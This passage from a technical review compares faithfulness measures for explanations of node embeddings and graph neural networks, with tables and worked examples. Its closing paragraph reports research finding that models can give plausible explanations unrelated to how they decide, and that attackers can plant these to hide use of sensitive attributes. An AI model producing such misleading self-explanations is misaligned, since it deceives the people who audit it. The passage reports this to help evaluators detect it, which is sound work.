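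Hit@5 also depends only on whether the predicted links are correct. Suppose Ben is the only correct link among Ana's five nearest neighbours. If a perturbation replaces all five and the new neighbours include Gus, another correct link, Ana's neighbourhood change is 1 but she still has a hit. Replacing one wrong neighbour with another doesn't affect Hit@5 either. And if PN compares averages, a hit gained for one node can cancel a hit lost for another. Kang and colleagues don't give a formula for PN or discuss why it is so small, so it is unclear how much each of these effects contributes.

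Neighbourhood change and PN don't always rank the methods in the same order. Across the eight methods in the table, Spearman's rho between the two measures is 0.81 on Cora, 0.29 on CiteSeer and 0.61 on PubMed, though eight methods are too few for precise estimates. On PubMed, removing two random edges replaced 72% of neighbours but had a PN of zero, while TAGE replaced 27% and had a PN of 0.012.

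A test based on clusters showed a much larger effect. On Cora, the share of a node's 20 nearest neighbours that were in its own cluster fell from 0.866 to 0.315 after the perturbation. However, this test takes both the clusters and the neighbours from the embedding, so it is closely related to neighbourhood change. Link prediction provides more independent evidence because it compares the embedding with edges in the data.

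### Why trivial explanations had high precision

Kang and colleagues also used three artificial graphs with planted patterns as references. Precision is the share of an explanation that belongs to the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern that the explanation includes. The table shows the results for graphs with planted houses and planted cycles.

| Explanation | Houses: precision | Houses: recall | Houses: NC | Cycles: precision | Cycles: recall | Cycles: NC |
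|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random edge | 0.934 | 0.156 | 0.492 | 0.900 | 0.150 | 0.277 |
| Two random edges | 0.943 | 0.314 | 0.817 | 0.895 | 0.298 | 0.994 |
| UNR-Explainer | 0.923 | 0.288 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.324 | 1.000 |

On the third graph, which had planted grids, the trivial explanations had a precision of 0.965 with one edge and 0.959 with two, compared with 0.943 for UNR-Explainer.

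The trivial explanations do well without any information about the embedding because few edges connect a pattern to the rest of the graph. Suppose one of a house's five nodes has two edges inside the house and one outside, and the other four have no outside edges. A random edge from a random node in the house then belongs to the house with probability (4 + 2/3)/5 = 0.933, almost the same as the precision in the experiment.

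Recall depends mostly on the size of the explanation. A house has six edges, so a one-edge explanation can have a recall of at most 1/6, or 0.167. Multiplying this by the precision of 0.934 gives the reported recall of 0.156. UNR-Explainer's explanations for the houses averaged 1.9 edges, and their recall was slightly below that of two random edges.

The embeddings also contained little information about the patterns. A logistic regression trained on them had two-class accuracies of only 0.583 for the graphs with cycles and 0.587 for those with grids. An explanation that matched the planted pattern might therefore not describe what the embedding depended on.

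Neighbourhood change separates UNR-Explainer from the trivial explanations more clearly on the houses but not on the cycles, where removing two random edges replaced 99.4% of neighbours.

### An explanation method that optimises its own score

UNR-Explainer achieves high neighbourhood change partly because it tries many sets of edges and keeps one with the highest score, while the random methods get only one attempt per node. On Cora, a random walk with restarts replaced all five neighbours for 32.7% of nodes, compared with 91.1% for UNR-Explainer. If every attempt had an independent 32.7% chance of success, the best of seven random walks would succeed for about 94% of nodes (1 − 0.673^7). More attempts would probably be needed, because some nodes' neighbours are harder to replace than others'. A fair comparison would give the random methods as many attempts as UNR-Explainer.

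The score is still useful. If the encoder gives the same vectors every time, a score of 1 means that removing those edges replaces all five neighbours. The PN results matter because the score does not show that UNR-Explainer would do better on a measure it did not optimise. If the encoder samples neighbours at random, the search may also select edge sets that scored well by luck, so the researcher should score the chosen edges again on new runs.

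### Reused embeddings and fixed classifiers

Measures of change in the embedding are better when people will use the same vectors for many tasks, or for tasks they haven't chosen yet. Vector shift is the most general, since a future classifier could depend on any direction. Neighbourhood change suits tasks that use nearest neighbours, such as search and recommendation. If a website recommends ten items at a time, setting m to 10 measures how many recommendations would change. Kang and colleagues found that their scores fell as the number of neighbours increased, so m should be chosen to fit the task, not to get the best result.

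PC is better than measuring change in the embedding when the embedding serves one fixed classifier. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained image networks to place pictures of the same class close together, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting vectors. Their explanations show which parts of an image supported a particular class. Their CIFAR-10 experiment had ten classes and vectors with 512 coordinates, so the classifier's probabilities depend on at most nine directions in the embedding. Movement in the other directions doesn't matter if the network is used only to sort images into those classes. But it could change the results if someone later uses the same vectors to search for similar images, and explanations of the class predictions might not identify the cause.

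Some embeddings serve several known classifiers. A library might use two classifiers on the same embedding, one to sort papers by subject and one to predict which papers need expert review. It can compute PC separately for each, since the papers listed in an explanation that is useful for the first classifier may have no effect on the second.

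## What the two measures say about the same explanations

Park and Neville computed both Spearman's rho and prediction change (PC) for six explanation methods on DeepWalk and LINE embeddings of two networks, so the two measures can be compared on four sets of scores.

### The experiment

The study used five graphs, but only the Wikipedia word network and BlogCatalog have both scores for all six methods. For the karate club, Park and Neville reported rho but not PC. For a network of 150 Enron employees, they counted how many managers each method ranked highly. That count measures how well the explanations match job titles more than how faithful they are. For the NeurIPS co-authors, they discussed the top-ranked names.

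Three of the methods rewire nodes and learn the embedding again. Greedy rewires one node at a time and adds up the changes in the classifier's probabilities. GNNExplainer, in the form used here, makes the same change but treats a node as important if the new predictions are hard to infer from the old ones. LIME measures how much nodes matter to predictions for nearby nodes, and Park and Neville averaged these local scores to get a global one. GENI learns to predict bridgeness from examples. Park and Neville's own methods, GRAPH-GD and GRAPH-wGD, use only the finished embedding.

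GRAPH-GD scores a node v by the average strength of the pull that further training on v would exert on its neighbours' vectors. GRAPH-wGD multiplies each pull by a weight:

score(v) = mean of [1 + max(0, cos(w_v − w_i, g_i))] × ‖g_i‖,

where w_v and w_i are the vectors of v and its neighbour i, g_i is the pull on w_i, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The weight rises from 1 towards 2 when the pull would move the neighbour straight towards v. In a model trained with negative sampling, g_i = (1 − σ(w_i · w_v)) w_v, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose v is at (1, 0) and has neighbours at (0, 1) and (2, 0). The pulls have strengths of 0.50 and 0.12, and the weights are 1.71 and 1, so GRAPH-GD gives v a score of 0.31 and GRAPH-wGD gives it 0.49.

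The test set was the 40% of nodes with the highest degrees. A tenth of the remaining nodes served as training data, so the Wikipedia classifier learned 40 labels from about 287 words. The table gives rho with bridgeness, and prediction change (PC) after rewiring the top 3% of nodes, the smallest of the three set sizes. Bridgeness has a rho of 1 because it is the reference.

| Method | Wikipedia, DeepWalk: rho | PC | Wikipedia, LINE: rho | PC | BlogCatalog, DeepWalk: rho | PC | BlogCatalog, LINE: rho | PC |
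|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.160 | 1.11 | 0.056 | 29.30 | 0.140 | 2.15 | 0.010 | 34.87 |
| LIME | 0.177 | 1.15 | 0.072 | 25.34 | 0.185 | 2.20 | 0.141 | 37.07 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.098 | 25.94 | 0.196 | 2.48 | 0.160 | 37.50 |
| GENI | 0.391 | 1.35 | 0.073 | 35.26 | 0.354 | 2.79 | 0.072 | 39.24 |
| GRAPH-GD | 0.197 | 1.45 | 0.158 | 24.31 | 0.268 | 2.60 | 0.141 | 37.42 |
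| GRAPH-wGD | 0.392 | 1.98 | 0.458 | 34.25 | 0.368 | 2.57 | 0.334 | 40.73 |
| Bridgeness | 1 | 2.03 | 1 | 37.23 | 1 | 2.73 | 1 | 41.29 |

GRAPH-wGD has the highest rho of the six methods for every embedding. It also has the highest PC in nine of the 12 comparisons across the three set sizes. But its best rho, 0.458, is moderate, and on the Wikipedia network with DeepWalk its rho is only 0.001 higher than GENI's.

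The methods differ much more in speed. These are the times for a single process:

| Method | Wikipedia, DeepWalk | Wikipedia, LINE | BlogCatalog, DeepWalk | BlogCatalog, LINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 214 hours | 29 hours | 902 hours | 69 hours |
| LIME | 157 days | 13 days | 583 days | 381 days |
| GNNExplainer | 192 hours | 30 hours | 850 hours | 70 hours |
| GENI | 14 minutes | 14 minutes | 2.9 hours | 2.9 hours |
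| GRAPH-wGD | 23 seconds | 67 seconds | 142 seconds | 233 seconds |
| Bridgeness | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

GRAPH-wGD is thousands of times faster than the methods that retrain the embedding. But someone who wants the nodes with the highest bridgeness can compute bridgeness directly, which takes 12 minutes on the Wikipedia network. GENI takes longer than that because it needs bridgeness scores to learn from. GRAPH-wGD's speed matters most for graphs much larger than these, where finding the clusters becomes slow.

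### How well the measures agree

One way to compare the measures is to rank the six methods by rho, rank them again by PC, and compute Spearman's rho between these two rankings. Park and Neville don't report this calculation, but their printed scores give the following results:

| Embedding | PC at 3% | PC at 5% | PC at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, DeepWalk | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia, LINE | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
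| BlogCatalog, DeepWalk | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| BlogCatalog, LINE | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.81 |

At 3%, the two measures rank the methods similarly for both DeepWalk embeddings, but their rankings are unrelated for LINE on the Wikipedia network. The agreement is also not stable. For LINE on BlogCatalog, it falls from 0.64 to −0.06 and then rises to 0.81 as more nodes are rewired.

Six methods are too few for firm conclusions. Two random rankings of six methods would have a correlation of at least 0.83 in absolute value about 6% of the time. Adding bridgeness as a seventh method raises the correlation for LINE on the Wikipedia network from −0.03 to 0.36. The methods are also not independent, since GRAPH-wGD modifies GRAPH-GD, and Greedy, LIME and GNNExplainer all depend on a classifier's predictions. The test itself also produces some agreement, because rewiring replaces more edges at nodes with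 high bridgeness.

Park and Neville tried eight weighting schemes for GRAPH-wGD, including one that lets pulls away from v count against it and others that ignore all but the most direct pulls. On the Wikipedia network with DeepWalk, rho ranged from 0.189 to 0.392, and the published version had the highest rho for all four embeddings. Park and Neville give only rho, but reporting PC for these eight versions and GRAPH-GD would have shown whether improving rho also improves PC when little else about the method changes. If they chose the published version because of these results, its rho is probably a little higher than it would be on new networks.

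### GENI's low rho and high prediction change

On BlogCatalog with LINE, GENI's rho is 0.072, the second lowest of the six, but its PC of 39.24 is the second highest. Its ranking could be wrong overall but right about the most important nodes. Or the differences in PC may be too small to mean much, since rewiring the nodes with the highest PageRank gives 38.72.

Park and Neville also measured neighbourhood change, counting the nearest 5% of nodes as neighbours. The table ranks GENI among the six methods on each measure, where 1 is the highest score. PC and neighbourhood change are both given at 3%.

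| Embedding | Rho | Neighbourhood change | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, DeepWalk | 2 | 4 | 3 (tied) |
| Wikipedia, LINE | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| BlogCatalog, DeepWalk | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| BlogCatalog, LINE | 5 | 6 | 2 |

For three of the four embeddings, rewiring GENI's nodes changed neighbourhoods the least, but GENI came first or second on PC. On BlogCatalog with LINE, rewiring its nodes replaced 31% of neighbours, compared with 51% for GRAPH-wGD's nodes and 35% for the highest-degree nodes. It should have replaced more if GENI had found the nodes that matter most to the whole embedding. GENI's nodes might happen to affect the directions the classifier uses, or its high PC might be partly noise. For the same embedding, GENI ranks second on PC at 3% but fourth at 7%, which makes its second place look less reliable.

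### Which of the claims hold up

Other methods exceed bridgeness on PC in five of the 12 comparisons, although Park and Neville describe it as a theoretical upper bound. The largest gap is for LINE on the Wikipedia network at 7%, where GRAPH-wGD scores 43.14 and bridgeness 38.88. The theorems don't provide such a bound, because they identify only the most important node and concern distances between vectors, not a classifier's predictions. Even on neighbourhood change, where Park and Neville also describe bridgeness as an upper bound, GRAPH-GD and GRAPH-wGD exceed it on BlogCatalog with DeepWalk at 5%.

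The karate-club results can't show which method is best. With DeepWalk, GRAPH-wGD has a rho of 0.683, GRAPH-GD 0.634 and GENI 0.633. On about 14 test nodes, the gap between the first two is a difference of 22 in the sum of squared rank differences, and swapping two correctly ranked nodes three places apart would account for 18 of that. The confidence interval for 0.683 alone runs from 0.22 to 0.89, which easily includes the other scores. The comparison also puts methods that need training data at a disadvantage, because they get only a tenth of the remaining 20 members, or two people.

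The scale of PC is also unclear, because neither the main text nor the appendix explains why some scores exceed the formula's maximum. If the scores are percentages and each node's probabilities add up to 1, GRAPH-wGD's PC of 1.98 means that about one percentage point of probability moved between classes for the average test node, compared with about half a point for Greedy. The methods would still rank in the same order, but few users of the classifier would notice the difference.

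*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) reports the faithfulness of random subgraphs beside that of the explanations, a control that these tables lack. It also describes the faithfulness measures as unreliable for a model that mostly predicted the most common class, a problem that could arise with any weak classifier.

The tables also lack unperturbed reruns, but the lowest score in each column is a rough upper limit on retraining noise. This is because a perturbation can't lower the expected PC below the noise level if the noise averages zero and is the same on both graphs. For LINE with 3% of nodes rewired, the limit is 24.31 on the Wikipedia network and 34.87 on BlogCatalog, or 71% and 86% of GRAPH-wGD's scores. For DeepWalk, it is 1.00 (for the nodes with the highest degrees) and 2.15, or 51% and 84%. The real noise could be much lower, but without knowing it, differences of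 one or two points between methods with LINE are hard to interpret. On BlogCatalog with LINE, PC for bridgeness fell from 41.29 to 38.95 as the share of rewired nodes rose from 3% to 7%, a bigger change than many of the differences between methods.

### Why LINE's scores are so much higher

At 3%, PC is 14 to 26 times as high for LINE as for DeepWalk, depending on the network and the method. Park and Neville suggest that DeepWalk's predictions change less because the two networks are dense and random walks weaken the effect of the perturbation. This is plausible, since a walk in a dense network can still take many other routes between clusters after a few edges are removed.

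However, their neighbourhood scores don't fit this explanation well. If walks weakened the perturbation, DeepWalk's neighbourhoods should have changed less than LINE's. On the Wikipedia network, rewiring GRAPH-wGD's top 3% replaced 69% of neighbours with DeepWalk and 56% with LINE. On BlogCatalog, the figures were 65% and 51%. Retraining noise can't account for all of DeepWalk's change, because rewiring the highest-degree nodes on the Wikipedia network replaced only 26% of neighbours. The perturbation substantially changed DeepWalk's embeddings but had little effect on its predictions.

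Retraining noise could also explain the gap, though this is untested, because LINE's predictions might vary more from run to run. Rotation of unaligned embeddings could also have raised PC without affecting neighbourhood change. Or the classifier might have given nearly equal probabilities to many labels when it used DeepWalk's vectors, leaving those probabilities little room to change.

They explain the similar results of GRAPH-GD and GRAPH-wGD with DeepWalk on BlogCatalog by saying that BlogCatalog's average degree is six times that of the Wikipedia network. But the node and edge counts they report give an average degree of about 65 for BlogCatalog and 77 for the Wikipedia network.

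### Why accurate measures can still disagree

Rho depends on the order of all the test nodes, while PC depends only on which nodes are in the top-q set. The Wikipedia network has 1,911 test nodes, and 3% of the whole network is 143 nodes. Suppose an explanation ranks the top 143 exactly as bridgeness does but reverses the order of the other 1,768. It has the same PC as bridgeness, but its rho is −0.58. Conversely, swapping the top 143 with the next 143 replaces every node in the top-q set but lowers rho only to 0.995.

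This could explain some of the results for DeepWalk on the Wikipedia network. GENI and GRAPH-wGD have almost the same rho, but GRAPH-wGD's PC is 47% higher. GNNExplainer has the same PC as GENI but half its rho. Top-q overlap with the reference would show whether GRAPH-wGD ranks more of the right nodes near the top, but Park and Neville don't report it.

The measures can also disagree because nodes have different effects together than separately. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people who link a cluster of chemists to a cluster of physicists. Rewiring either one changes little, but rewiring both leaves the model with no information about where the clusters belong relative to each other. Cleo and Dev each link a smaller group to the rest of the network, and neither has a substitute. The results might look like this, with no noise:

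| Nodes rewired | PC |
|---|---|
| Ana | 0.03 |
| Ben | 0.02 |
| Cleo | 0.10 |
| Dev | 0.08 |
| Ana and Ben | 0.50 |
| Cleo and Dev | 0.18 |

A reference based on single effects ranks the four people Cleo, Dev, Ana, Ben. An explanation with the same order has a rank correlation (rho) of 1 and, with q = 2, a prediction change (PC) of 0.18. An explanation with the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev has a rho of −0.6 and a PC of 0.50. Both measures are correct, but they capture different effects. The top two people in the first explanation are those whose links matter most while everyone else's stay in place, and the top two in the second are the pair whose links matter most together.

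Ana and Ben would have high bridgeness if they had many links between the clusters, because bridgeness counts a node's edges even when those edges have substitutes. The second explanation could therefore do well on both measures if bridgeness were the reference. But nodes whose edges have hundreds of substitutes can also have high bridgeness, and rewiring even a large set of them might have little effect.

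Greedy's top 3% had the lowest PC of the six methods for three of the four embeddings, even though its scores, like PC, come from changes in predictions. Joint effects might also help explain this result, since Greedy could have missed nodes like Ana and Ben that matter mainly together. Alternatively, retraining noise could have made its ranking partly random.

### Conflicting criteria for the same explanation

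Similar conflicts arise for explanations of ordinary classifiers, without any retraining. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common criteria can reverse each other's rankings. Two of them are fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus, which they call comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The third, explanation infidelity, uses the size of the scores. It treats them as predictions of how far the output will fall after a perturbation and averages the squared errors:

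infidelity = mean of (predicted change − actual change)².

The proof uses the four-feature model from the earlier comparison of fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus. The explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest gives each feature a score equal to the effect of removing it alone, so its infidelity is zero. The other two explanations have infidelities of 0.064 and 0.070. The table ranks the explanations on each criterion and labels each one by its two highest-scoring features.

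| Top features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Best | Worst | Worst |
| 2 and 3 | Middle | Best | Middle |
| 3 and 4 | Worst | Middle | Best |

Any two of the criteria rank at least two of the explanations in opposite orders. This happens even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output. As with Ana and Ben, the features have different effects together than alone. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur with real models.

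Shanklin and colleagues argue that many disagreements like these are not measurement errors. Faithfulness requires an explanation to describe the model accurately, but a list of important features does not specify what it claims about them. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to support it. A researcher who turns faithfulness into a number must therefore make three choices:

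- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to compare with the original
- the assessment, meaning which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning how to combine the results into one score.

They describe eight existing criteria in these terms. For example, comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment, a drop in the predicted class's probability, and differ only in their comparisons.

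The right choices depend on what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices in which US lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order of adding the factors, gives the first two factors 2 points each. A notice with two reasons would then name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, so the notice would omit the changes that help the applicant most.

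They also describe the reverse case, in which either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so single effects give neither any credit. Ana and Ben are in much the same position, since either is enough to hold the clusters together. If no one else affects the outcome of rewiring them, Shapley values would give Ana 0.255 and Ben 0.245, well above Cleo's 0.10. Dividing joint effects this way therefore helps find nodes that substitute for each other, but it can hide the most useful correction in the credit example.

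Shanklin and colleagues' account doesn't fully cover the tests used for node embeddings. They restrict it to evaluations that keep the model fixed and alter its input, which excludes tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR. PC for DeepWalk and LINE also requires retraining, so it falls outside the account too. The account also concerns explanations of single outputs, while Park and Neville's explanations are global. It is still useful as a checklist. PC compares embeddings of the original graph with embeddings of a graph whose top-q set has been rewired, assesses the absolute change in each test node's probabilities, and aggregates the changes by averaging over test nodes. Rho with bridgeness has no such comparison step, because it doesn't test how the model responds to a change.

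### Evidence from graph neural networks

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that nobody can interpret a faithfulness score for a graph neural network without knowing the perturbation used. They show that the choice of perturbation can change the score by as much as the measure's whole range, depending on the model and graph. A bank that reported only the score could choose a perturbation that made its explanations look faithful.

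Their experiment shows a smaller effect. It compared networks that produce their own explanations, using a sufficiency score that is higher when changes outside the explanation affect the prediction less. When the perturbation could replace the rest of the graph with parts of another graph as well as delete random edges, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When it only deleted random edges, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84. The order changed, but the scores are averages over five random seeds with standard deviations of 1 to 3 points, so the two networks may not differ.

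Azzolin and colleagues also criticise measures of necessity, including fidelity-plus, for not penalising irrelevant edges. For example, when a one-layer network predicts a label for the first node in a chain, the prediction can depend only on that node and its neighbour. An explanation containing only the edge between them gets the same fidelity-plus as one containing every edge in the chain, because removing either set of edges isolates the first node.

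The researchers' solution is to remove a fixed number of randomly chosen edges from the explanation. If only one edge is relevant, removing one at random hits it half the time in an explanation of two edges and a tenth of the time in an explanation of ten. In a test on GSAT, the researchers enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of elements to the top 90%. The new score fell from 54 to 34, while robust fidelity-plus, which removes a random share of the explanation's edges, rose slightly from 18 to 21.

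PC has a related weakness even when every explanation contains the same number of nodes. Suppose 20 of the 143 nodes in a top-q set cause the entire change in predictions. PC is the same whether the other 123 are moderately important nodes with substitutes elsewhere or nodes that don't matter at all. Rewiring random groups of ten nodes from the set and averaging the results could help distinguish these cases, but it would require retraining DeepWalk for each group.

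Most responses to these problems change the test. According to *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026), earlier researchers changed how they perturbed the graph but kept the explanation fixed. The paper describes edge scores based on a gate that gradually turns each edge off. The scores add up to the difference in output between the intact graph and the graph with every edge turned off, so they assume a particular meaning of removal. For node embeddings, this suggests that an explanation should state whether its scores refer to deleting a node, rewiring it or changing its features.

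Faithfulness measures can also agree on an explanation that is wrong. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied networks that select part of a graph as the explanation and predict the label from that part. They found that these networks can predict as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label, and that most faithfulness measures can miss this. For example, the component that selects the nodes could infer the label from the whole graph, then pass on one meaningless node for "yes" and another for "no". Removing the selected node would change the prediction and keeping only that node would preserve it, so the explanation could score well on both necessity and sufficiency. Azzolin and colleagues also found that such explanations can arise naturally, and that an attacker can plant them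 to hide a model's use of sensitive attributes.
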